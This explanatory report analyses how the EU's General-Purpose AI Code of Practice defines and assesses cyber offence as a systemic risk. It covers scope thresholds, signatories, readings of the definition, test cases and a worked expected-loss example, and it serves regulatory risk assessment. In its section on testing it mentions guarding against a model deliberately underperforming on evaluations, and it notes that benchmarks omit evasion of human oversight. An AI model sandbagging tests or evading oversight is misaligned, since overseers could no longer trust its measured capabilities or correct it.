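# Cyber offence as a systemic risk in the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice: a definition without numerical thresholds

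## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and who must assess cyber risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary European Union rulebook for companies that develop large AI models. Independent experts wrote it to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns only the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter agrees to assess four risks for every such model. One is cyber offence, roughly the risk that a model helps someone carry out large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical ones. The chapter does not specify how many deaths or how much financial loss would make that risk too great. Each developer sets its own limit and justifies it to the AI Office, the part of the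 European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are the standard example. The legal definition, in Article 3(63) of the Act, excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. In practice, the first test is the amount of computation used in training. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 10^23 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The European Commission applies the rules to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

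Within this broad group, the Act singles out general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Its definition of "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, is narrower than the ordinary meaning. It covers only risks specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, public security or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that build on the model.

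The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways for a model to enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which developers and regulators are to judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure CSET gives for general-purpose models as a whole. The Commission can change this threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. According to CSET, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all in the systemic-risk class by July 2025.

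The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must take into account. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* shows that the list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training computation. The European Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Tool access matters for cyber risk because a model that can run code and reach a network can do more damage than one that can only write text.

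A developer whose model meets the capability condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52(1), quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, this period can start as soon as the developer knows that the model will meet the condition, which may be well before training ends. The Commission can designate the model even if the developer does not notify it. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer may challenge the presumption of systemic risk by arguing from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no such risk despite its training compute.

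### What the Act requires, and what the Code is for

Article 55 places four duties on the developer of a model in this class, in addition to the duties that fall on every general-purpose developer. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces them in the wording of July 2026:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
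- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Cyber offence falls under the second duty, because it concerns harm that people might do to others with the model's help. The fourth duty, which is easily confused with it, is to protect the model itself from attackers, for instance to prevent its theft. These duties all apply to models released under an open-source licence too. The Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation work, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

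The AI Act does not specify how a company should "assess and mitigate" risk, which could mean anything from a short memo to a year of testing. The Code exists to fill that gap. According to the European Commission, thirteen experts led the drafting over three rounds of consultation, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

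The Code is based on Article 56 of the Act, under which the AI Office encourages the drafting of codes of practice. In the article's original wording, given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives assess whether a code covers the Act's obligations. The Commission and the board have found this Code adequate, so a developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is available.

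Following the Code is probably good evidence that a provider complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive. The AI Office can still find that a signatory's handling of cyber risk falls short. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but it attaches the presumption of conformity to harmonised standards. The text therefore does not support CSET's description of the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies with the Act.

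Signatories get more predictable enforcement, because the European Commission intends to focus on whether they adhere to the Code. They may withdraw at any time, and if the text changes, they decide again whether to sign the new version.

A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It reports its measures to the AI Office and explains why they are enough. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code, so the Code has some influence even on companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

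### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM and a number of smaller firms. It had listed 28 in April. By September eight small organisations had left the list and one had joined, while all the large developers remained.

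The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies assess cyber offence. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk class. A company that has no such model and plans none can choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter, and the list of signatories does not show which of these companies signed it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears separately, because it signed the Safety and Security chapter and nothing else. It announced this on 31 July 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. For cyber offence xAI is thus in the same position as a full signatory. It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

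Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to TechInformed, it called the text too restrictive and said Europe was heading down the wrong path. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

A second code, on labelling AI-generated images, video and text, has caused some confusion. The Commission gathered more than 180 signatures for it in 2026, and Meta did accept this one (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). It has no bearing on cyber offence.

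### Dates and fines

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. It promised that, until then, it would work with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment and treat them as acting in good faith. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

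Since August 2026 the AI Office has had a full set of powers, which *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes article by article. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Corrective measures can go as far as taking a model off the market. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it put cybersecurity first among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

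The maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act's better-known ceiling of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, not to a poor assessment of cyber risk.

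### The signatory's task

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware, or in how it is set up, that lets an attacker do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the maker of the product knows about it or has a fix ready. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or machines so that the attacker can demand payment for releasing them. Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and systems needed to provide essential services such as electricity, water, hospital care and payments.

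The signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess, accept and reduce systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before launch, and the AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory then takes each model through five steps.

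The signatory first identifies the risks. Cyber offence is always on the list, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The signatory also looks for other systemic risks itself, and writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. In a cyber scenario, a criminal group might use the model to find a zero-day in hospital software, write an exploit for it and use that exploit to spread ransomware.

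The signatory then analyses the risks by gathering what is already known, from research literature to patterns in past incidents, and testing the model itself. The tests may include benchmarks, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and studies of how much more people achieve with it than without it. The signatory uses this evidence to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number, a score or a verbal judgement.

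The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate with acceptance criteria it wrote into the Framework beforehand, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. CSET stresses that the criteria come first. A company chooses its own tolerance for risk, but because it has to commit to the criteria in advance, it cannot quietly relax them when a launch date approaches. This constraint is real but limited, because a company can also revise its Framework. Much therefore depends on whether the AI Office closely examines the reasons for a revision.

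If the risk is too high, the signatory mitigates it. The signatory can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse or grant access in stages. It must also secure the model against theft. Then it assesses the risk again. Development and release may go ahead only when every systemic risk is acceptable.

Finally, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report before release, explaining why it judged the remaining risks acceptable. After release, it reports serious incidents. Signatories have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, which CSET regards as a serious weakness because outsiders can hardly check the reasoning.

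The steps repeat whenever the reasons for the original decision no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools or someone has found a way around its safeguards.

The law uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute to determine which models the rules cover. A developer can work out from its own training plans whether a model will reach it, and a developer that disagrees with the result must show why. The threshold doesn't measure how good a model is at finding vulnerabilities, but it gives both sides a common starting point. Neither Article 55 nor the Code has a similar figure for how much cyber harm is too much, whereas laws in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by casualties and dollars of damage. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore set different limits and both be following the Code. An AI Office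 official who thinks one of them has set its limit too high has no threshold to cite and must challenge the company's reasons.

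## Deciding whether a cyber risk falls within the Code's definition

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines cyber offence in two sentences in Appendix 1.4(3). The first covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. Under the second, the risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, or significantly raising the damage their operations could do. A model might do either by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing exploits, helping to carry out an operation or letting an attacker hit many more targets.

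### The definition sets the subject of the assessment

Every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to assess cyber offence, whatever the model can do, so the duty to assess does not depend on the definition. Under point (1) of Measure 2.1 of the Code, the signatory searches for systemic risks itself, and under point (2) it adds the four specified systemic risks, including cyber offence, with no preliminary test. A developer that believes its model is useless to hackers may be able to keep the assessment short, since the Code asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, but it cannot leave the assessment out.

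The definition matters at the next stage because the signatory bases its scenarios, tests and tiers on it. A company that thinks the definition covers only attacks on power grids will test for different things than one that thinks it also covers mass theft of bank passwords.

A cyber harm outside the definition can still be identified as a systemic risk under point (1). Under that point, the signatory starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes critical infrastructure and economic security. It then checks each candidate risk against the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 and decides whether it is systemic. The Code already classifies cyber offence as systemic, but the signatory may conclude that a harm outside the definition is not systemic and needs no further work.

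### What each phrase requires

A model can enable an attack by making it possible, but under the second sentence of the definition, a model that makes attacks much easier or much more damaging also counts. The developer's intentions are irrelevant, and no attack needs to have happened yet. The signatory assesses a risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

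The term "enabling" leaves open what a model should be compared with. A model helps an attacker only if the attacker can do more with it than without it, and the alternative might be ordinary hacking tools or a rival company's model. A signatory that compares its model with an equally capable rival will find almost no uplift, and if every developer did this, no model would count as enabling an attack. The Act's definition of systemic risk favours a comparison with less advanced models, as explained below.

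"Large-scale" and "sophisticated" appear together without an "or", so on ordinary grammar an attack must be both. If either were enough, the definition would cover every mass spam campaign and every skilled break-in at a single firm, most of which have little to do with the most advanced AI. But neither adjective has a fixed measure. Scale could mean the number of victims, the number of countries or the size of the consequences. For example, an attack on one grid operator has a single direct victim but may leave a whole region without power.

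Recital 110 of the Act supports counting consequences. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help readers interpret a law but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists examples of systemic risk, including disruptions of critical sectors and an event that starts a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", a whole field of activity or a whole community. "Up to" describes how far the harm could reach and sets no minimum, so an attack that cripples half a city is not too small to count.

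"Sophisticated" has to describe the attack rather than the attacker. Otherwise the definition would exclude a model that lets a beginner carry out an expert's attack, even though lowering the barriers to entry is one of the two effects it lists. It is less clear how to treat an advanced technique that models have made routine. If "sophisticated" means difficult by current standards, the technique falls outside the definition once enough models can carry it out, although it can still do as much damage as before. Measuring sophistication by the skill a human would need without AI avoids this problem and suits a definition concerned with barriers to entry.

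The Code's glossary mostly settles whether "including on critical systems" is an example or a requirement. Under the glossary, "including" introduces a non-exhaustive set that is also the minimum the term requires. An attack can therefore fall within the definition without affecting a critical system, but an assessment that ignores critical systems is incomplete. For instance, a signatory could not test its model against office networks and leave out industrial controls.

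Critical systems are a wider group than critical infrastructure, which the Code gives only as an example. Article 3(62) of the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Article 2(4) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557, the EU's law on the resilience of critical entities. Under that definition, a system qualifies if it is necessary for an essential service, with no minimum number of people served or euros at stake.

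"Significantly" occurs twice, also without a number. It qualifies two alternatives, and either is enough: a model might turn beginners into competent attackers, or it might let experts do more damage than before. Both alternatives concern large-scale sophisticated attacks, because the sentence begins with "This includes", and "this" refers to the risk of such attacks in the sentence before. A model that only helps people break into personal email accounts lowers the barrier to attacks the definition doesn't cover. In the Code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a pair of commas makes it clear that both alternatives concern work on weapons. The cyber definition lacks the second comma, so a reader could wrongly take "lowering the barriers to entry" on its own, as covering anything that brings newcomers into cybercrime.

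### The Act's own definition of systemic risk

The Code's definition is based on Article 3(65) of the Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) ties to the most advanced models; it must have a significant impact on the Union market; and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code repeats these conditions as "essential characteristics". A signatory does not have to prove that cyber offence as a whole meets them, but it needs these provisions when it is unsure whether a particular kind of attack belongs in the assessment.

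Lawyers disagree about what the definition's terms mean. *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) introduced the best-known attempt to map the disagreements. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary began with Chapter V of the AI Act, which contains the Article 55 duties, rather than with the definitions in Article 3. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law and treats systemic risk as a flexible category.

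The word "specific" matters most for cyber offence. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to read it:

- The whole category of risk must be new with the most advanced models. Support for cyber-attacks would then fail, because older models can provide it too.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.
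- The risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if older models share them. Ordinary text generation could then be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open law, but conclude that comparing risk levels is the right reading of the current one. This reading fits the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They reject the reading based on shared capabilities partly because the Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if any text generator had them. The Code also counts against the category reading, because its list includes cyber offence, which could not be there if a risk had to be wholly new.

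The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups took a similar view in July 2025. In their statement at the start of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

For a signatory, this means asking how much more its model lets an attacker do than less advanced models would. The answer changes as stronger models appear. An older model can lose its systemic-risk status although it is as dangerous as before, which Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". The same could happen to a hacking technique. An attack that only the best models can carry out one year may be possible with a free, downloadable model the next, and its risk would then no longer be specific to the frontier.

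The "Union market" condition matters less for cyber-attacks, since nearly all large ones cause financial losses, but it could matter for espionage. Hacker and colleagues contrast a narrow reading, limited to economic and commercial interests, with a broad one, in which the market is a legal order that includes fundamental rights. They prefer the broad reading but admit that the wording is not conclusive, because Article 3(65) requires an impact on the market as well as on rights or security.

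The value-chain condition is hard to apply to cyber offence. Hacker and colleagues understand it as spread from a model into the services and applications other companies build on it, whereas damage from a cyber-attack spreads through the victims' networks. The condition does fit if the offensive capability spreads along the chain, in which case every coding assistant or agent built on the model may offer an attacker the same help.

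Appendix 1.2.2 adds six contributing characteristics, which are not required but strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. They are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off chain reactions, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm. Self-spreading malware can have all six. A covert theft of documents has fewer, though it cannot be reversed once a foreign government has read them.

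Under recital (i) of the Code, signatories who remain in doubt should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. These considerations can conflict. For example, a scam that costs pensioners hundreds of millions of euros is both likely and severe, which favours including it. But if criminals could run it just as well with a much older model, the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, which counts against including it under the Act's definition. The recital does not rank the two considerations, but the Act is binding law and the Code is voluntary, so the definition in Article 3(65) of the Act should probably set the outer limit. Severity can then help signatories interpret words that the Act leaves open, such as "large-scale" and "sophisticated".

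### How the wording changed

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it listed "risks related to offensive cyber capabilities" among six kinds of systemic risk. That phrase would cover almost anything a model does for a hacker. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) narrowed it to capabilities that could enable large-scale sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, and this wording now causes most of the difficulty in applying the definition.

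By July 2025 the drafters had made two further changes to the definition. They removed "offensive cyber capabilities", leaving "risks from enabling" attacks. This made the definition consistent with the rest of the second draft, which already listed such capabilities separately as a source of risk. In notes to that draft, the drafters had explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" and that many also have beneficial uses. They also added the wording on barriers to entry and potential impact. The second draft had mentioned barriers only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The change makes the definition more demanding in one respect, because a signatory now has to ask how much difference its model makes to attackers, not only what the model can do.

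In a box in the second draft, the AI Office said the list might belong in official guidelines instead of the Code, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code. The list stayed in the Code. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 gave no exhaustive list or method for determining a model's systemic risk.

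Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) come closest to explaining why they left out figures in the drafting principles of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", which companies might satisfy on paper without achieving their purpose. They also wanted a text that they could update quickly as the technology changed, and they dropped the earlier draft's key performance indicators. None of this addresses how much damage counts as systemic. The concern about proxies applies poorly to damage figures, since deaths and financial losses are the harm itself, whereas training compute is only a stand-in for capability. Oliver and colleagues also wanted measures specific enough that providers clearly understand how to meet them, which is an argument for figures.

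The Code may set no minimum death toll or financial loss for a simpler legal reason. Such a minimum would in effect have narrowed the definition in Article 3(65), and a voluntary code cannot amend the Act.

### Figures elsewhere in EU law

EU lawmakers sometimes write numerical thresholds into digital law. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the strictest duties begin at an average of 45 million monthly users in the Union, as Hacker and colleagues note. Under Article 3(61) of the AI Act, one kind of "widespread infringement" requires harm to people in at least two member states besides the one where it began.

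The closest parallel is in EU cybersecurity law. The NIS2 Directive is the EU's general law on the security of networks and information systems, and Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, adopted in October 2024, applies it to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and similar digital businesses. Under Article 3 of the regulation, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the company direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €4 million, the limit is €200,000. An incident that causes a death is also significant, whatever the financial loss.

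The Code also uses figures in some places. On protecting models from theft, it describes an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. As an example of how to present a risk estimate, it gives "X-Y EUR damage", with the numbers left for the signatory to fill in.

These examples show that EU law can use damage figures, but the €500,000 limit would not work as a definition of cyber offence. It determines when a single company must report a single incident, after the company has begun to count its losses, and it is low because it is meant to give early warning. A signatory has to estimate future harm to many victims, with or without a threshold. A figure would be more useful later, when the signatory decides how much risk to accept, but the Code sets no figure there either.

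### Four test cases

Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write a clumsy notice about a missed parcel and sends it to fifty million people to trick them into entering their card details. This phishing campaign is large-scale and may cause high total losses, but it is not sophisticated. A much older model could also have written the notice, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. The risk is best read as falling outside the definition.

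The answer changes if the model researches each recipient, writes fifty million different messages and keeps up a convincing conversation with everyone who replies. The campaign is then an example of "attack scaling", which the definition mentions. Readers would disagree about whether it is sophisticated or ordinary fraud on a larger scale. Severity favours including it, and so does specificity if older models cannot do the same. A signatory should also consider whether the campaign belongs under harmful manipulation, another specified systemic risk, which covers deception aimed at large populations. Even for the crude version, the signatory should check under Measure 2.1(1) whether there is a systemic risk to economic security.

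An intrusion can be sophisticated without clearly being large-scale. For example, a foreign intelligence service might use a model to enter one ministry's network, stay there for a year and copy documents without disrupting anything. The network may well be critical infrastructure, since Directive 2022/2557 covers central government, though it exempts bodies that work in national security, defence or law enforcement. But the Code treats attacks on critical systems as one kind of large-scale sophisticated attack, so an attack on a critical system must still be large-scale to fall within the definition.

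Taken alone, the intrusion probably falls outside the definition. A reader who measures scale by consequences could disagree if the stolen files concern every taxpayer in the country, or if the ministry's network connects to those of other governments. A reader who limits the Union market to commerce would be more confident in excluding it. However, a single intrusion is rarely the right thing for the signatory to examine, because a model that can get into one well-defended ministry with little human help can probably get into fifty, and many users may have access to it. The risk from the model then falls within the definition, even though this one intrusion probably does not. This reasoning does not apply if human experts did the difficult part of the intrusion and the model only translated documents or tidied up code.

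Ransomware that closes hospitals in several member states, causing two deaths and €300 million in losses, looks like the easiest case. On the best reading, it falls within the definition because it disrupts an essential service, affects several countries and does irreversible harm to patients. The Code sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so the answer would be the same with no deaths and €100 million in losses. These figures matter much more under US state laws.

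A ransomware attack on hospitals in several countries may not clearly count as sophisticated. Ransomware groups can cause enormous harm by simple means, such as a stolen password or a flaw that the hospital should have fixed months earlier, so someone who insists on technical novelty could exclude the attack. The rule on doubts applies here because the harm is severe, "sophistication" is a vague word, and coordinating an attack across several countries itself takes some skill. The model's contribution is a separate question. If the criminals used the model only to correct the spelling of the ransom note, the attack is almost no evidence of risk from the model, even if many hospitals closed.

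In the last case, a model can find serious flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has used it in an attack. This case falls within the definition more clearly than the other three. The definition lists automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as examples, and Article 3(65) covers reasonably foreseeable harm as well as actual harm. The harm could be widespread because an exploit for a program that millions of organisations run can work against all of them until they install a fix.

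Readers can dispute how large the risk is. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, and a developer may give access only to people it has vetted. Both facts affect the estimated probability of harm, and therefore the decision on release, but the risk remains part of the assessment.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a similar, real case, which GGI, a network of advisory firms, uses as a case study in its account of the EU rules on systemic risk. In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and restricted a preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A significant gain in either ability could be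 enough to meet the Code's definition, so a signatory with such a model would have to assess its exploit-writing even if it judged the improvement in finding flaws to be small.

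## Estimating the risk when no figure is prescribed

After a signatory has worked out which attacks count as cyber offence, it must estimate how likely its model is to contribute to them and how much harm would follow.

### Scenarios and outside information

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) covers risk scenarios in a single sentence, Measure 2.2, which requires "appropriate" ones and leaves their number and level of detail to the signatory. Later steps build on these scenarios, so if none involves industrial control systems, the signatory may never find out how well its model can attack them.

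*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team, based mainly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combined types of attacker, target and method, then kept combinations that were common in past attacks, realistic and likely to get worse with AI. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, for example ransomware against a small and a large company, to explore whether AI lets the same attackers take on better-defended targets. A drawback of choosing partly by past attacks is that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different approach, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

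Measure 3.1 concerns "model-independent information", meaning evidence that is not about one particular model. The signatory can use research literature, past incidents, market analyses, forecasts and interviews with experts. For cyber risk, this information is mainly useful for establishing a baseline of how much harm attackers already cause without the model.

The baseline depends heavily on the source. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the USD 16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 with an early 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs about USD 500 billion a year worldwide, thirty times as much. The larger figure also includes response costs and spending on defence, and its 90% confidence interval runs from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. Success rates are harder still to establish, because they require a count of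 failed attacks as well as successful ones. As Murray and colleagues point out, attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

### Testing the model

Under Measure 3.2, the signatory must test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they weren't looking for. Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate within the test setting (internal validity), informative about the model's behaviour outside it (external validity) and reproducible.

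Appendix 3.2 is meant to keep tests from underestimating a model's abilities. Testers must try to draw out its full abilities, for instance by giving it better tools or more computing time, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also be at least as skilled at getting results from the model as the attackers in the scenario. A signatory whose scenario involves a well-funded criminal group therefore can't rely on a quick test with a plain chat window.

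The computing time a model is given can greatly affect its test score. Anterola and colleagues report results from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, in which an intrusion takes 32 steps. Raising the limit on what models could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A score from such a test means little unless the signatory also reports the token limit.

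The appendix contains a few figures, all about the testing process. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and three years of relevant work as one possible qualification for a tester. Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The signatory can go without them if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

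External validity is the hardest of these requirements to meet for cyber offence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that models have carried out multistep attacks on their own in cyber ranges without active defences. A real bank may have staff and software that detect an intruder and shut down access, so a 60% success rate in a range doesn't mean a 60% chance of breaking into the bank. The Code's glossary suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This helps a reader interpret the score but doesn't show how much lower the real success rate would be.

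### What the benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well widely used benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, after checking its classifications against a sample that human experts had labelled.

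On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned its general reliability. That leaves about 7% for everything else on the two lists, including offensive cyber capabilities. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI development.

These results are strong evidence that a signatory cannot assess cyber offence with general-purpose benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about cyber evaluation as a whole, because the six benchmarks tested areas such as general knowledge, common sense and social bias. None was a dedicated cyber test, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out coding benchmarks.

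Many of the specialised tests available by then were unsuitable for estimating risk. Murray and colleagues reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for scoring. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Cybench soon became too easy. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93%. They excluded the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and preferred the 32-step range, which tests whether a model can connect the stages of an attack. Cyber evaluation has moved closer to the Code's concerns since *Bench-2-CoP*, but a signatory has to keep replacing its tests.

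Murray and colleagues also found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving attackers access), so they had to infer a model's usefulness for phishing partly from its performance on technical tasks. This gap is serious because phishing was the scenario in which they estimated the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025.

### From test results to expected loss

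A signatory needs more than a test score to estimate risk. Measure 3.3 requires it to model the risk by setting out the pathways from the model's abilities to actual harm. The methods must again be at least state of the art, and they must build on the scenarios.

Suppose a scenario concerns ransomware attacks on hospital groups. Without the model, criminals make forty attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs EUR 50 million. Multiplying the three numbers gives the expected annual loss:

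40 × 10% × EUR 50 million = EUR 200 million.

With the model's help, the criminals make sixty attempts and 15% succeed:

60 × 15% × EUR 50 million = EUR 450 million.

In this invented example, the model raises the average annual loss by EUR 250 million. Each successful attack still costs EUR 50 million, so the whole increase comes from the average number of successful attacks rising from four to nine a year.

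Here the model raises both the success rate and the number of attempts, and the two effects reinforce each other. Either increase alone would add EUR 100 million in losses. A signatory that tests how often attacks succeed but ignores how many more people might try would therefore miss most of the added loss.

The signatory can learn something about the success rate from technical tests, but very little about the number of attempts, which also depends on how profitable the attacks are and how much criminals fear arrest. It may estimate the loss per successful attack from past incidents, but ransom payments and recovery costs vary widely from year to year. The table shows the effect of uncertainty in all three inputs. The baseline stays at forty attempts and a 10% success rate, and the loss per successful attack is the same with and without the model.

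| Case | Attempts with the model | Success rate with the model | Loss per success | Annual loss without the model | Annual loss with the model | Added loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 50 | 12% | EUR 20m | EUR 80m | EUR 120m | EUR 40m |
| Central | 60 | 15% | EUR 50m | EUR 200m | EUR 450m | EUR 250m |
| High | 80 | 20% | EUR 100m | EUR 400m | EUR 1,600m | EUR 1,200m |

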